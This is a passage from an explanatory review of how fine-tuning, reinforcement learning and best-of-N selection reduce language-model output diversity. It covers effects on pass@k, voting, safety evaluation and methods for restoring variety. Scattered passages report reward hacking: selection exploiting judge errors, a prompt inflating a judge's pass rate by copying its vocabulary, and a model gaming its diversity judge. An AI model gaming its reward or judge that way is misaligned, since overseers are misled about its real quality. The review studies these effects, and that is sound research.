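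Kirk and colleagues also tried penalties from 0.01 to 1, and higher penalties gave less varied and generally worse summaries. In theory, diversity should have recovered, because the ideal solution moves closer to the starting model as the penalty grows. They offer no theory for this result, but it shows that the formula can fail to predict even the direction of the change in a real training run. The 0.0001% in the 80/20 case therefore describes the objective and is not a forecast for any particular model.

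### Where Olmo 3 lost its diversity

In April 2026, Karouzos and colleagues traced the loss of output diversity through each stage of training. They compared 13 versions of the 7-billion-parameter Olmo 3 on 15 tasks, drawing 16 answers to each prompt. The Think models were trained to reason before answering, and the Instruct models were trained to answer directly. Both went through supervised fine-tuning, then DPO, then reinforcement learning. Six RL-Zero models went straight from pretraining to reinforcement learning.

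The table shows how much each stage changed per-prompt diversity in meaning, as a percentage of the pretrained model's:

| | Think | Instruct | RL-Zero (average) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Supervised fine-tuning | −62 | −38 | – |
| DPO | −4 | −23 | – |
| Reinforcement learning | +4 | −5 | −7 |
| Remaining | 38 | 34 | 93 |

Most of the diversity loss came before reinforcement learning, and in the Think models almost all of it came from supervised fine-tuning. Karouzos and colleagues connect this to the training data. The Think models were trained on about 2.3 million responses written by two models, QwQ-32B and DeepSeek-R1. The Instruct data came from a wider range of sources, and after fine-tuning, the Instruct models' outputs were more varied than the Think models' on 13 of the 15 tasks.

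The Instruct models, however, started from the fine-tuned Think model rather than the pretrained model. The Think model had kept 38% of the original diversity, and fine-tuning on the broader data raised this to 62%. Supervised fine-tuning can therefore increase output diversity as well as reduce it. The two datasets also differed in format and subject, so the number of teachers may not be the only cause.

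DPO then removed much more diversity from the Instruct models, probably because they had more left to lose. The final figures, 38% and 34%, are close. Karouzos and colleagues conclude that data determines when the loss happens and how sharply, but not where it ends. Two series of models, one derived from the other, are limited evidence for such a broad conclusion.

They also suggest that dropping the KL penalty may help, as in RL-Zero. But the Think and Instruct models had no KL penalty during reinforcement learning either, so its absence can't explain why RL-Zero kept so much more diversity. RL-Zero skipped the two earlier stages, and it also improved much less. Its models answered 50% to 61% of GSM8K's school maths problems correctly on the first attempt, compared with 93% for Think and 80% for Instruct.

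The loss of diversity also depended on the reward. The RL-Zero models trained on instruction-following kept 99% of the original diversity, while those trained to pass programming tests kept 88%. The loss varied by task as well. In the Instruct model, reinforcement learning removed 37% of the pretrained model's diversity on GSM8K, although the average loss over all tasks was only 5%.

To test whether reasoning first was responsible for the lost diversity, Karouzos and colleagues made the Think models answer directly. They report that diversity didn't recover, which is true for most tasks, but their summarisation figures look different. On Reddit posts, the final Think model's diversity doubled from 0.16 to 0.32, close to the pretrained model's 0.35. Summary quality dropped considerably on at least one summarisation task, so some of this diversity may have come from bad summaries.

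### Wrong answers and genuine narrowing

Some lost diversity is welcome. A model that gives 16 different wrong answers is more varied than one that gives the right answer 16 times. To separate this from a real loss of approaches, Karouzos and colleagues measured diversity once over all 16 answers and again over the correct ones alone. The share of the loss that counts as genuine narrowing is

$$\frac{\text{fall in diversity among correct answers}}{\text{fall in diversity among all answers}}.$$

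If diversity falls by 0.20 overall and by 0.05 among correct answers, a quarter of the loss is genuine and the rest comes from removing mistakes.

The share of the loss that was genuine varied widely by task. It was 83% on IFEval, which tests whether a model follows precise formatting instructions, and 57% to 64% on the maths tasks. It was lower on the programming tests MBPP (38%) and HumanEval (under 10%). The programming figures may be too low, because measures designed for code still showed that the trained models' correct programs had become more alike in structure.

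This split also helps predict what best-of-N would do. A judge that only checks correctness can reduce diversity by removing wrong answers, but it scores all correct answers equally, so it can't genuinely narrow the range of correct answers to a prompt. A reward model that ranks correct answers by style or length could cause both kinds of loss. Karouzos and colleagues didn't test best-of-N, but running the same calculation on the answers selected in repeated best-of-N runs would show which kind of loss a particular judge produces.

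Stories and questions about values have no list of correct answers to filter by. In story-writing, both final models kept about 37% of the pretrained model's diversity, and an AI grader preferred their stories more than 97% of the time. Some of the lost stories were surely bad, but nobody can tell how many.

### Judge, optimiser or data?

The loss of diversity can't be attributed to the judge, the optimiser or the training data alone. The judge determines which answers become more likely, but Kirk and colleagues' results show that the same judge can have different effects depending on how developers use it. The optimiser determines how strongly a preference affects the output, and Slocum and colleagues increased diversity by changing only the objective. Olmo 3 shows that a model can lose most of its variety by imitating a narrow dataset, before any stage that ranks its answers.

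But judges and optimisers also shape the data. The teacher models that wrote the Think data had been trained with reinforcement learning, so the student may have inherited a loss of diversity that began there. A dataset of best-of-N winners would pass on its judge's preferences in the same way.

To compare the two methods fairly, researchers would start both from the same model, use the same prompts and judge, and adjust N and $\beta$ until the average rewards matched. They would then compare the diversity of repeated answers to each prompt. Otherwise, the comparison would mostly show which method had optimized the reward more strongly.

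The two losses often add up, because developers usually apply best-of-N to models that have already gone through the other training stages. The final Olmo 3 models had about 1.8 effective modes per prompt, compared with 3.4 before any of this training. Best-of-N has less diversity left to remove from such a model, but it also can't restore much, because it can raise any one answer's probability only by a limited amount.

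## What does lost diversity cost in alignment and evaluation?

When a model's answers are nearly all alike, there are fewer distinct options to select from later. The answers can also share mistakes, so combining several of them no longer corrects errors. Evaluators may overrate such a system or miss its rare failures, and some users may never see the views or methods they need. But less variety is fine for some tasks, because people want the same answer every time.

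### Smaller gains from later selection

Best-of-N relies on differences between candidates. If their scores follow a bell curve with mean $\mu$ and standard deviation $\sigma$, the expected score of the winner is

$$\mu + \sigma E(N),$$

where $E(N)$ is the expected highest of N draws from a standard bell curve, which is 1.03 at N = 4 and 1.77 at N = 16. Halving the spread therefore halves the gain over a single draw. Extra candidates are an expensive way to make up for this. With half the spread, it takes about 31 candidates to match the original gain from best-of-4, and nearly 3,000 to match best-of-16.

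*Predicting and improving test-time scaling laws via reward tail-guided search* (Li, Qian and Mou, 2026) uses this formula to predict the gain from a large N after drawing only a few responses. The method assumes only that the upper tail of the scores looks like a bell curve. When Li, Qian and Mou scored 5,000 completions of a maths solution by a small Llama model, most of the distribution was irregular, but the upper tail fitted a bell curve well.

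Lost diversity does harm only when a later stage samples from the narrowed model. Suppose a model learns to reproduce the winners of best-of-4 exactly. A second round of best-of-4 then raises the mean score by only 0.74 of the original standard deviations, compared with 1.03 in the first round, because the two rounds equal one round of best-of-16.

The formula measures the spread of scores, not variety in content. If ten different methods all get the same score, choosing by score gains nothing. Variety in content helps when attempts that use the same method tend to succeed or fail together. Suppose one method solves a problem 90% of the time and another solves it 10% of the time, but we don't know which is which. If we pick one method at random and use it for all four attempts, at least one answer is correct 67% of the time. If we use each method twice, at least one answer is correct 99%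 of the time, although the average success rate per attempt is 50% in both cases.

In *Are We Measuring Strategy or Phrasing?*, Lee, Kim and colleagues (2026) tested whether a wider range of approaches helps on maths problems that have at least three workable ones. They told three models which approach to use, then built candidate sets that covered different numbers of approaches but had the same size and average quality. Sets with more approaches gained more from best-of-N, majority voting and repeated attempts. In a separate test, training a model to look for several approaches helped mainly on problems where the model could carry them out.

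*BoN Appetit Team at LeWiDi-2025* (2025), an entry in a competition on tasks where human annotators disagree, reports a similar pattern without that control. The best possible gain from selection rose with the variety of the predictions, but predictions also varied more on harder problems, where there was more room to improve.

### Better first attempts, worse repeated attempts

Pass@k is the chance that at least one of $k$ attempts at a problem is correct. If each attempt succeeds independently with probability $p$, pass@k equals $1-(1-p)^k$. Fine-tuning can raise pass@1 while lowering pass@k for larger $k$.

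Dang, Baek and colleagues (2025), in *Weight Ensembling Improves Reasoning in Language Models*, saw this when they fine-tuned two small models on maths solutions for ten passes through the data. First-attempt accuracy kept improving, but pass@k peaked earlier and then fell. For one of the models, the best result from any saved version and the result from the last version were:

| Attempts | Best version | Last version |
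|---|---|---|
| 2 | 56.5% | 54.7% |
| 4 | 66.6% | 64.8% |
| 8 | 76.0% | 73.7% |

The losses are only about two percentage points, but they came from training that was still improving the first attempt.

Pass@1 can rise while pass@8 falls if success becomes more uneven across problems. For example, if a model solves each of two problems half the time, its pass@1 is 50% and its pass@8 is 99.6%. If, after training, it always solves the first problem but solves the second only 10% of the time, pass@1 rises to 55% and pass@8 drops to 78%. Dang and colleagues saw the same kind of split, with the model increasingly settling on one answer to each problem, whether right or wrong.

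Averaging the parameters of an early and a late version of the model recovered most of the loss. On a harder set of maths problems, the averaged model did 5% to 7% better than the last version when each could make many attempts and a judge or a vote chose among them. This suggests that the last version had lost useful variety, though averaging also improved first attempts.

Pass@k doesn't always fall. When Dang and colleagues fine-tuned a larger model on general reasoning data, its pass@k still improved, but more slowly. Reinforcement learning can raise pass@k. *Understanding Diversity Collapse in RLVR via the Lens of Overtraining* (2026) reports that training only on problems with no observed successes lifted pass@256 above the base model's on difficult tests. The declines were larger when the model was trained on problems it already solved more often.

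Variety can fall even when pass@k holds steady or rises. In one of Lee and colleagues' experiments, reinforcement learning raised a 3-billion-parameter model's pass@32 from 60.3% to 64.4%, but the expected number of different approaches among 16 correct solutions fell from 2.30 to 1.79. Pass@k depends only on how often the model is right, so it doesn't measure how many different correct methods the model uses.

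### Mistakes that no longer cancel out

Voting and averaging work best when errors are independent. If errors are correlated, extra votes soon add little. *Odds Law* (2026), a theoretical paper on how groups of problem-solvers become reliable, gives the effective number of independent voters among $n$ voters with correlation $\gamma$ as

$$\frac{n}{1+(n-1)\gamma}.$$

With a correlation of 0.2 between voters, 15 voters are worth about four independent ones, and adding more voters never makes the group worth more than five. If most voters make the same mistake on some questions, a large enough vote will get those questions wrong almost every time.

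Language models share many errors even without selection. *Shared Item-Level Error Limits the Aggregation of Small Language Models* (2026) tested models on rough numerical estimates and found that errors had a correlation of 0.91 between two draws from the same model and 0.59 between different models. In one test, averaging 15 models didn't reduce the bias at all, though it would have reduced it by a factor of 3.9 if the errors had been independent.

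*Do Large Language Models Know Colombian Law?* (2026) found that when models got a multiple-choice question wrong, they picked the same wrong option 87% of the time on average. A vote among 15 models scored 84.3%, below the best single model's 90.5%, although at least one model was right on 98.4% of questions. Using better models may not solve this, because more accurate models tend to share more of their errors, according to *Correlated Errors in Large Language Models* (2025).

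Selection by a flawed judge can turn a minority mistake into the majority answer. Suppose 70% of a model's responses give the right answer and 30% give the same wrong answer, which the judge always scores higher. A majority vote over 15 ordinary responses is wrong 5% of the time. But best-of-4 returns the wrong answer 76% of the time, so a majority vote over 15 best-of-4 winners is wrong about 99% of the time, and adding more votes would make it wrong more often.

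### When a larger N makes answers worse

A judge can score correct answers higher on average and still select wrong ones when N is large. *Tail Competition Explains Scaling in Best-of-N Sampling for Verifiable Problems* (Yano, Ishibashi and Oyamada, 2026) treats best-of-N as a competition between the highest-scoring correct answer and the highest-scoring wrong one.

Suppose the scores of correct answers follow a bell curve with mean $\mu_c$ and standard deviation $\sigma_c$, and those of wrong answers follow one with mean $\mu_w$ and standard deviation $\sigma_w$. The highest of N draws from a bell curve is roughly its mean plus $\sqrt{2\ln N}$ standard deviations. The means matter most when N is small, but the standard deviations matter more as N grows. If correct answers have the higher mean but wrong answers vary more, accuracy first rises and then falls. The two maxima are about equal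 at

$$N^* = \exp\left(\frac{(\mu_c-\mu_w)^2}{2(\sigma_w-\sigma_c)^2}\right).$$

If correct answers score 1 point higher on average and the standard deviations are 1 for correct answers and 1.5 for wrong ones, the crossover comes at about N = 7. If the standard deviation for wrong answers is 1.2 instead, it comes at about N = 270,000. The formula ignores how common correct answers are, so it gives only a rough scale, not the best N.

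Yano and colleagues scored 10,000 responses for each of 2,878 combinations of a problem and a model. In 71% of cases, correct answers had the higher average score but wrong answers varied more. Most of these cases needn't go wrong at a practical N, however. With one small reward model, the share of correct selections was:

| N | All problems | Problems where selection backfired |
|---|---|---|
| 32 | 32.6% | 15.8% |
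| 256 | 35.1% | 16.3% |
| 1,024 | 36.1% | 15.1% |
| 4,096 | 37.1% | 10.3% |

A fall in the last column follows partly from how that column is defined, but the overall average did not show it. The decline also started well above the 4 to 16 candidates people usually draw. Repeated training could still reach that range, since six rounds of training on best-of-4 outputs are equivalent to best-of-4,096 if each model learns the selected distribution exactly.

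The experiment measured accuracy, not diversity. But if best-of-N picks the same kind of overrated wrong answer each time, its picks will also be more alike, and voting over several runs won't correct the error.

### Scores that flatter the winners

A response can score highly because it is good or because the judge overrated it. Picking the highest score favours both good and overrated responses, so the winner's score overstates its quality on average, an effect statisticians call the winner's curse.

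Hu and Tang (2026), in *The Winner's Curse in LLM Self-Improvement Loops*, give a formula that also applies to best-of-N. If true quality has standard deviation $s$, the judge's error has standard deviation $e$, and both are independent bell curves, the error accounts for this fraction of the apparent gain:

$$\frac{e^2}{s^2+e^2}.$$

When quality and scoring error vary equally across candidates, half the gain in score comes from error. At N = 4, the score rises by 1.46 points while quality rises by 0.73. Drawing more candidates increases both gains but doesn't change error's share of the score gain.

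Hu and Tang studied models that rewrite their own instructions and keep a rewrite if it scores better on a small test. With 16 test questions, the final score was 13 to 20 percentage points higher than the accuracy on new questions. With 256, the gap was 1 to 5 points. Comparing the first and last instructions on 64 unused questions removed the average bias in the reported gain, but individual estimates were still off by about 6 points.

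Grading the best-of-N winner again with the same judge removes only the errors that change between gradings. If the judge always overrates numbered lists, it will overrate them again. Wahi describes a working system in which a revised prompt raised a judge's pass rate for explanations from 23.1% to 80.0% by copying the judge's preferred vocabulary, but the system was no more precise at identifying defects.

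Even a diversity score can become inflated this way. Lee and colleagues used reinforcement learning to reward solutions that one judge classified as different in approach. During training, the number of approaches fell by 18% when counted by that judge and by 38% when counted by a second judge not used in training. They concluded that the model had learned to produce solutions that mainly the first judge would classify as different.

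Testing a judge on pairs of responses can also overstate how well it will do at best-of-N. A judge that gets each pair right 90% of the time, with independent errors, would rank a good response above all seven flawed ones only 48% of the time. Real errors aren't independent, since all seven comparisons involve the same good response, but *Time to REFLECT* (2026) found a similar drop when judges of AI research agents had to pick a verified result over four to seven flawed alternatives.

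The winner's curse is easy to overlook outside AI too. In *Winner's Curse Drives False Promises in Data-Driven Decisions*, Bastani, Bastani and McLaughlin (2026) examined 55 papers on data-driven decisions in a leading management journal and found that 53 used an evaluation method prone to the curse.

### Failures that selection hides

Suppose 5% of a model's responses to every prompt are unsafe, and a perfect judge picks the safest of eight. The selected response is unsafe only if all eight are, which has a probability of $0.05^8$, or about 4 in 100 billion. An evaluator who tested only selected responses would almost certainly never see a failure. An evaluator who tested 60 responses sampled without the judge would have a 95% chance of seeing at least one.

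In this example, the low figure is accurate for the selected system, which is much safer, but not for the base model. The base model's failures return if the developer switches selection off to save money or releases the model without the judge. Someone might also find a prompt that fools the judge.

The figure also optimistically assumes that every prompt has the same unsafe rate and that the judge catches every unsafe response. If half of the responses are unsafe on a tenth of prompts and none are unsafe on the rest, the average is still 5%, but all eight candidates are unsafe about once in 2,560 runs. If a yes-or-no judge misses 11% of unsafe responses, as Jev did on one test set, about 1 in 170 selected responses is unsafe even when every prompt has the same 5% rate. The average unsafe rate and N are therefore not enough to estimate how safe the selected responses are.

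### Missing views and methods

People who get only one answer each can't tell what selection has removed. If a system almost never returns the answer that a fifth of people prefer, as in the earlier 80/20 case, each reply may still look reasonable. Someone has to compare many replies to see the gap. If those replies become training data, the next model has few examples of the missing answer to learn from.

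The position paper *The Homogenization Problem in LLMs* (Rios-Sialer, 2026) argues that AI safety should treat the loss of diversity as a central problem. Rare outputs can contain unusual knowledge, cover uncommon but serious situations, and represent people who already appear too little in training data. In a small case study, Claude 3.5 Haiku wrote love stories about a nurse. When the prompt left the nurse's gender open, the model usually wrote about a woman in a heterosexual relationship. Even when a story began with a nurse "and his partner", it sometimes reinterpreted the phrase so that the nurse was a woman. The study used one prompt and one older model, without best-of-N selection, but a judge that favoured the usual story would make the others even rarer.

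It is often hard to prove that the missing answers were as good as the ones that remain. Researchers can check this in board games because they can work out which moves are optimal. *When Reasoning Narrows the Move* (2026) found that ordinary fine-tuning on game moves often removed more variety than the improvement in accuracy required. Training on several optimal moves for each position preserved some of that variety. The study used small games and mainly one family of models.

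### When less variety does no harm

Many questions have only one right answer, and users lose nothing when a model gives it every time. Part of a measured fall in diversity can therefore be the removal of mistakes, which is the quality control described earlier rather than narrowing.

In *What pass@k Cannot Measure*, Rath, Dandekar and colleagues (2026) trained a small Qwen model on school maths problems, either with reinforcement learning or by fine-tuning on the shortest correct solution out of eight. Reinforcement learning reduced the average number of different final answers per problem by 1.30, while fine-tuning increased it by 0.56.

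The fine-tuned model produced more distinct answers than the one trained by reinforcement learning, but each problem had only one correct answer, so the additional answers were wrong. The model trained by reinforcement learning was right on the first attempt 63% of the time, compared with 57% for the fine-tuned one. For equal numbers of wrong answers, the gap in variety shrank to between 2% and 3%.

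The wording of the correct solutions was about 15% less varied after reinforcement learning than after fine-tuning, so some of the narrowing was real. But the two models did about equally well when they had 8 or 32 attempts, so on this test, at least, the less varied wording didn't detectably hurt performance.

Variety among wrong answers can be useful even when only one answer is right. If a model is right 40% of the time and its mistakes are spread over many answers, the right answer usually wins a vote among its responses. If the other 60% of its responses all give the same wrong answer, the vote usually fails. In one well-known experiment, voting raised accuracy on school maths by 17.9 percentage points. *Beyond Exponential Decay* (2025) attributes voting's success on school maths to errors that differ between attempts.

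Consistency is sometimes the aim, as when a model refuses clearly harmful requests or a company wants every customer to hear the same refund policy. Rios-Sialer, who worries about uniform outputs, also describes alignment as a deliberate attempt to make models converge on safe behaviour. The concern is that training may also narrow other behaviour.

### What an evaluator should report

Evaluators should first state how much variety the task calls for. If a task has several good answers, they should report diversity among acceptable responses separately from diversity among all responses.

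The results need to include unselected responses from the base model and selected ones at several values of N. For safety, the spread of failure rates across prompts matters as well as the average. If the developer has also trained the model, the comparison should include the version from before that training. On harder maths problems, Rath and colleagues' reinforcement-learned model did no better on the first attempt than the model they had started with. Comparing it only with their fine-tuned models, which scored about 3 percentage points below the starting model, could have suggested that reinforcement learning had improved it.

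An evaluation should report two quality scores, each with a margin of error: one from the judge that selected the outputs, and one from people or a judge not used for selection. If the selecting judge's score rises much more than the independent score, selection is probably exploiting the judge's mistakes.

Evaluators should measure diversity across the winners of repeated runs, assess wording and content separately, and report a suitable baseline. Lee and colleagues found that common metrics could usually distinguish one approach from two but were much worse at distinguishing two from three. A language model that sorted solutions by approach agreed with human labels 85% of the time. They also checked their conclusions with a second model, which helps guard against any biases in the first.

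For questions with short answers, simpler measures may be enough. *Predicting Inference-Time Scaling Gains from Labeled Validation-Set Output Statistics* (2026) uses the share of responses that give the most common answer and the share of response pairs with the same answer. If three of four responses give the same answer, these are 75% and 50%. Both take little compute, but neither measures how the model reached its answers.

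## Which ways of selecting keep more diversity?

A developer who wants more varied outputs can weaken the selection, choose several responses as a set, widen the pool of candidates, retrain the model or merge the candidates into one answer. Each option lowers quality, takes more computing time or reduces safety. Researchers designed some of these methods for a different problem, reward hacking, in which selection exploits a judge's mistakes.

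### Selecting less strictly

The simplest way to keep more diversity is to use a smaller N, but this also reduces the gain in score. If scores are normally distributed, the best of two samples scores on average 0.56 standard deviations higher than a single sample, about half the gain from best-of-4.

Another option is to draw N responses, discard those that score below a fixed threshold and pick one of the rest at random. The program also needs a rule for when nothing passes, such as refusing or taking the top candidate. As with a yes-or-no judge, the passing responses keep their relative shares however large N is. Drawing one response at a time and stopping at the first that passes gives the same result with less computation. If 80% of responses pass, this takes 1.25 draws on average.

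Soft best-of-N keeps the scores but uses them as weights in a lottery, as in Ferbach and colleagues' model of people choosing among pictures. The program draws N responses and picks response $i$ with probability

$$\frac{e^{r_i/T}}{\sum_{j=1}^{N} e^{r_j/T}},$$

where $T$ is an adjustable temperature, which Ferbach and colleagues fix at 1. (Aminian and colleagues write $\beta$ for $1/T$.) At a very low temperature this is ordinary best-of-N, and at a very high one it amounts to a single draw from the base model.

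To compare these rules, suppose the judge scores every pasta recipe 0.9, every curry 0.8 and every omelette 0.7. The program draws four candidates, except in the first two rows:

| Rule | Pasta (A) | Curry (B) | Omelette (C) | Effective number | Average score |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Single draw | 60% | 30% | 10% | 2.45 | 0.850 |
| Best-of-2 | 84% | 15% | 1% | 1.61 | 0.883 |
| Best-of-4 | 97.4% | 2.6% | 0.01% | 1.13 | 0.897 |
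| Soft, $T = 0.1$ | 78.8% | 18.6% | 2.6% | 1.81 | 0.876 |
| Threshold at 0.65 | 60% | 30% | 10% | 2.45 | 0.850 |
| Threshold at 0.75 | 66.7% | 33.3% | 0.01% | 1.89 | 0.867 |

The effect of a threshold depends on how high it is. At 0.65 every recipe passes, so neither the mix nor the average score changes. At 0.75 almost no omelettes pass, although they score only slightly below the threshold. Soft selection keeps all three dishes but shifts the mix towards pasta.

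All of this variety involves a trade-off. Using best-of-2 for 80% of requests and a single draw for the rest could give nearly the same shares and average score as soft best-of-4, with fewer than half as many draws.

Unlike ordinary best-of-N, soft selection takes into account how far apart the scores are. If pasta scored only 0.001 above curry, ordinary best-of-N would favour it as strongly as before, but soft selection at $T = 0.1$ would raise a pasta candidate's odds against a curry by only 1%. At this temperature, much worse responses are still rarely chosen. If three candidates score 0.9 and an unsafe one scores 0.3, the unsafe one is returned 0.08% of the time. At $T = 1$ this rises to 15%, so with a safety judge it would be wise to discard responses that fail before sampling from the rest.

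Each extra candidate also adds less selection pressure than the one before. *Soft Best-of-n Sampling for Model Alignment* (2025) proves that as $N$ grows, the distribution of selected outputs approaches the optimal solution of KL-penalised reinforcement learning, with $T$ in the role of $\beta$, and that the gap shrinks at a rate of $1/N$. In the dinner example, pasta's share therefore levels off at 83%, whereas ordinary best-of-N moves it towards 100%. But, like $\beta$, the temperature has to suit the scale of the judge's scores.

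Using a threshold can also be less safe than best-of-N. If every candidate passes, but half have a 0.1% risk of harm and half have a 2% risk, choosing among them at random gives an average risk of 1.05%. Best-of-4 with an accurate judge lowers that to 0.22%. Whether the difference matters depends on the harm.

A single threshold for all prompts also suits safety classifiers better than reward models. A probability of harm should mean the same thing for every prompt, but a reward model's score of 2 might be good for one question and poor for another.

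The argument that thresholds and soft selection keep diversity rests mostly on arithmetic like this. Aminian and colleagues studied soft best-of-N as a defence against reward hacking and found that it helped most when the reward model was poor.

### Why regularisation may not help

Regularised best-of-N sounds like a remedy for lost diversity because it keeps the output close to the base model. Jinnai, Morimura and colleagues (2024), in *Regularized Best-of-N Sampling to Mitigate Reward Hacking for Language Model Alignment*, propose two versions. One subtracts a KL penalty from the score. For a single chosen response, the divergence from the base model is just $-\ln \pi_{\text{ref}}(y \mid x)$, so the program picks the candidate with the highest value of

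$$r(x,y) + \beta \ln \pi_{\text{ref}}(y \mid x).$$

This has the same form as typicality bias, except that the bonus for likely text is deliberate. With a large enough $\beta$, the program returns the most probable candidate.

The other version penalises a response for being far from the rest of the pool, as measured by embeddings:

$$r(x,y) - \frac{\beta}{N}\sum_{y'} \big(1 - \cos(y,y')\big).$$

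With a large $\beta$, this picks the most central candidate. If recipes for the same dish have a similarity of 1 and recipes for different dishes have a similarity of 0, it picks a recipe for the most common dish in the pool. With four candidates and random tie-breaking, pasta's share would rise from 60% to 71% even if the judge had no preference.

A penalty on each chosen response favours the base model's most common outputs and doesn't preserve the spread of its outputs. It could still protect some variety if the judge strongly favoured a rare mode, because the penalty would then pull the selection back towards more common ones.

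Jinnai and colleagues drew up to 128 responses to each prompt, chose among them with fairly weak reward models and scored the winners with a stronger one. On a set of general instructions, the embedding version beat ordinary best-of-N in every setting, while the KL version often only matched it. The extra computation was small, but they had to tune $\beta$ for each combination of model, dataset and judge. In *Evaluation of Best-of-N Sampling Strategies for Language Model Alignment*, Ichihara, Jinnai and colleagues (2025) explain the benefit as protection against the worst plausible errors in the reward model. Both papers are about reward hacking, so their better scores aren't evidence of greater diversity.

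### Choosing several responses together

If the goal is a dataset or a list of suggestions, the program can choose responses that are good individually and different from one another. Amin and colleagues do this with an algorithm called GRADES, which is the mixed rule in their comparison of ways to select training data. It looks for a set $A$ of $K$ responses with a high value of

$$F(A) = \sum_{i} q_i^{\alpha}\, \max_{j \in A}\big[q_j^{\alpha}\, s_{ij}\big].$$

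The sum runs over all candidates in the pool. The term $s_{ij}$ is the similarity of two candidates, from 0 to 1. The term $q$ is the judge's score, rescaled so that the worst candidate is near 0 and the best is near 1. The exponent $\alpha$ sets how much quality matters. A set scores well if it contains a good and similar response for most candidates, especially the good ones.

The algorithm starts with an empty set. At each step it computes how much each remaining candidate would increase $F$, then adds the one with the largest increase.

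A pool might contain six pastas, three curries and one omelette, with a similarity of 1 within a dish and 0.2 between dishes. If $\alpha = 0$, the algorithm ignores quality and picks a pasta first, which gives $F = 6.8$. A second pasta would add nothing, while a curry adds 2.4, so the algorithm picks a curry next and then the omelette, which adds 0.8. Amin and colleagues prove that in any pool with such clear-cut groups, the algorithm picks one response from every group before repeating any, if $K$ is large enough.

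Including quality in the selection can undo this. With scores of 0.9, 0.8 and 0.7, the rescaled qualities are 1, 0.5 and almost 0. At $\alpha = 0.75$, the default in the experiments, the omelette adds nothing to $F$, so the algorithm may leave it out. Because the rescaling uses only the best and worst scores in the pool, this can happen even when the omelette is nearly as good as the rest.

Checking every possible set would take too long, but the step-by-step method always reaches at least $1 - 1/e$, or about 63%, of the highest possible $F$. The proof relies on diminishing returns, meaning that adding a response to a set never raises $F$ by more than adding it to a smaller set within that set would.

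The guarantee applies only to $F$. The set may not contain 63% of the modes, and a model trained on it may not improve. If the embeddings treat two wordings of the same recipe as different dishes, a set of only pasta recipes can have a high $F$. GRADES can also discard all but the top-scoring candidates before it starts selecting, and the guarantee then applies only to those that remain. For code, Amin and colleagues suggest measuring similarity by how programs behave in tests. Where no measure is reliable, they recommend random selection.

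Covering every mode does not necessarily keep the original proportions. Choosing one recipe of each of the three kinds makes omelettes a third of the set, although they were a tenth of the base model's suggestions. That is fine for a list shown to a user, but training on such sets would teach a model to suggest omelettes much more often than before.

Amin and colleagues measured the cost in reward by fine-tuning Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct on eight selected responses per prompt:

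| Selection | Average reward | Embedding diversity |
|---|---|---|
| $\alpha = 0$ (difference only) | −2.33 | 0.328 |
| $\alpha = 0.25$ | 1.85 | 0.293 |
| $\alpha = 0.75$ | 0.91 | 0.286 |
| $\alpha = 2$ | −0.23 | 0.278 |
| Eight highest rewards | 3.22 | 0.238 |

A small weight on quality, $\alpha$, raised the reward a lot with a moderate loss of diversity. Larger weights lowered both reward and diversity, although Amin and colleagues describe a larger $\alpha$ as generally increasing the pressure for reward. This may be because, when $\alpha$ is high and the set already contains a top response, weaker candidates add almost nothing to $F$, so the remaining choices are close to arbitrary. Developers would need to test different values of $\alpha$ instead of assuming that raising it steadily increases reward as diversity falls.

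### Widening the pool

Zhang and colleagues propose verbalized sampling, which changes the prompt to counter typicality bias. As *The Hitchhiker's Guide to Agentic AI* (2026) describes it, the user asks in one prompt for several responses, such as five jokes about coffee, along with their probabilities, and a program then picks one according to those probabilities. The method requires no training, only one longer generation. It probably helps that the earlier answers are in the model's context as it writes the list, so it can avoid repeating them.

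The probabilities themselves may matter less. *No Single Best Model for Diversity* (2026) compared verbalized sampling with a plain request for all the answers. With up to 50 answers per question, the plain request covered 89.8% of the possible answers with GPT-4o and 88.6% with Llama 8B. Zhang and colleagues' original verbalized sampling prompt covered 68.6% and 79.2%. Moving the request for probabilities to the same position as the plain request raised coverage to 84.3% and 89.8%, which suggests that much of the gap came from where the instruction was placed. Either prompt may still beat ordinary repeated sampling.

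A more varied pool doesn't guarantee more varied winners. If every pool contains one pasta, one curry and one omelette, a judge that ranks pasta first will return pasta every time. With four independent draws from the base model, it would return pasta slightly less often, since some of those pools contain no pasta. A more varied pool therefore works best with a threshold, soft selection or returning several answers.

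A higher sampling temperature also widens the pool of candidates, but it can add bad ones. *Vector Policy Optimization* (2026) trains models to produce candidates that do well on different parts of a reward. On multi-step questions, the starting model gave the most distinct candidates, but the best of 30 scored only 0.42 because many of them scored zero on everything. The best of 30 scored 0.73 after ordinary reinforcement learning and 0.83 after training for variety. In separate runs, no temperature between 0.7 and 1.5 closed the gap between the two trained models. A single answer, however, scored about 0.66 after training for variety and 0.74 after ordinary training.

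*PRISM* (2026) also trains for a wider pool and reports that models keep more of their diversity during later reinforcement learning on maths and code.

Another source of variety is the pretrained version of the model, from before it learned to follow instructions. Samuel, Chang and Iyyer (2026), in *Recovering Diversity Without Losing Alignment*, counted the distinct answers among ten responses to open-ended prompts. The pretrained version of Qwen3-4B gave 8.8 on average and the instruction-tuned version gave 2.6. But adding the pretrained version's responses to the pool requires a good filter, because it met all the formatting instructions on only 35% of test prompts, compared with 82% for the instruction-tuned version, and complied with 41% of harmful requests, compared with 4%.

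### Training on pairs of similar quality

Samuel and colleagues use those pretrained responses to retrain the instruction-tuned model. Their method, ReDiPO, builds preference pairs for DPO. For each prompt, it works as follows:

1. Draw 16 responses from each version of the model.
2. Have the instruction-tuned version rewrite the pretrained responses in its own style, keeping their content.
3. Remove responses that a safety judge rejects or that a reward model scores well below the instruction-tuned average.
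4. Form pairs whose rewards differ by no more than a fixed amount.
5. In each pair, prefer the response that is less similar to its nearest neighbour in the pool, and keep the quarter of pairs with the largest difference.

An earlier method, DivPO, trains the model to prefer the most unusual response from a high-reward group over the least unusual one from a low-reward group. Each pair therefore trains the model for both quality and diversity, whereas ReDiPO holds quality roughly constant.

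These are the average numbers of distinct answers in ten:

| Model | Before | DivPO | ReDiPO | Pretrained version |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen3-4B | 2.56 | 2.57 (0%) | 6.00 (+134%) | 8.78 |
| OLMo-3-7B | 5.57 | 5.23 (−6%) | 7.43 (+33%) | 8.17 |
| Llama-3.1-8B | 5.16 | 4.97 (−4%) | 7.42 (+44%) | 8.79 |

When asked ten times to name a combat sport, the instruction-tuned Llama answered boxing eight times. After ReDiPO, it answered boxing four times and named four other sports. Telling the models to give unusual answers worked less well, producing 3.75, 6.34 and 5.21 distinct answers on the three models.

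The comparison with DivPO needs some caution because Samuel and colleagues wrote their own implementation, which treated improbable text as diverse. Improbable wording can still express a common idea, so another measure of diversity might have worked better.

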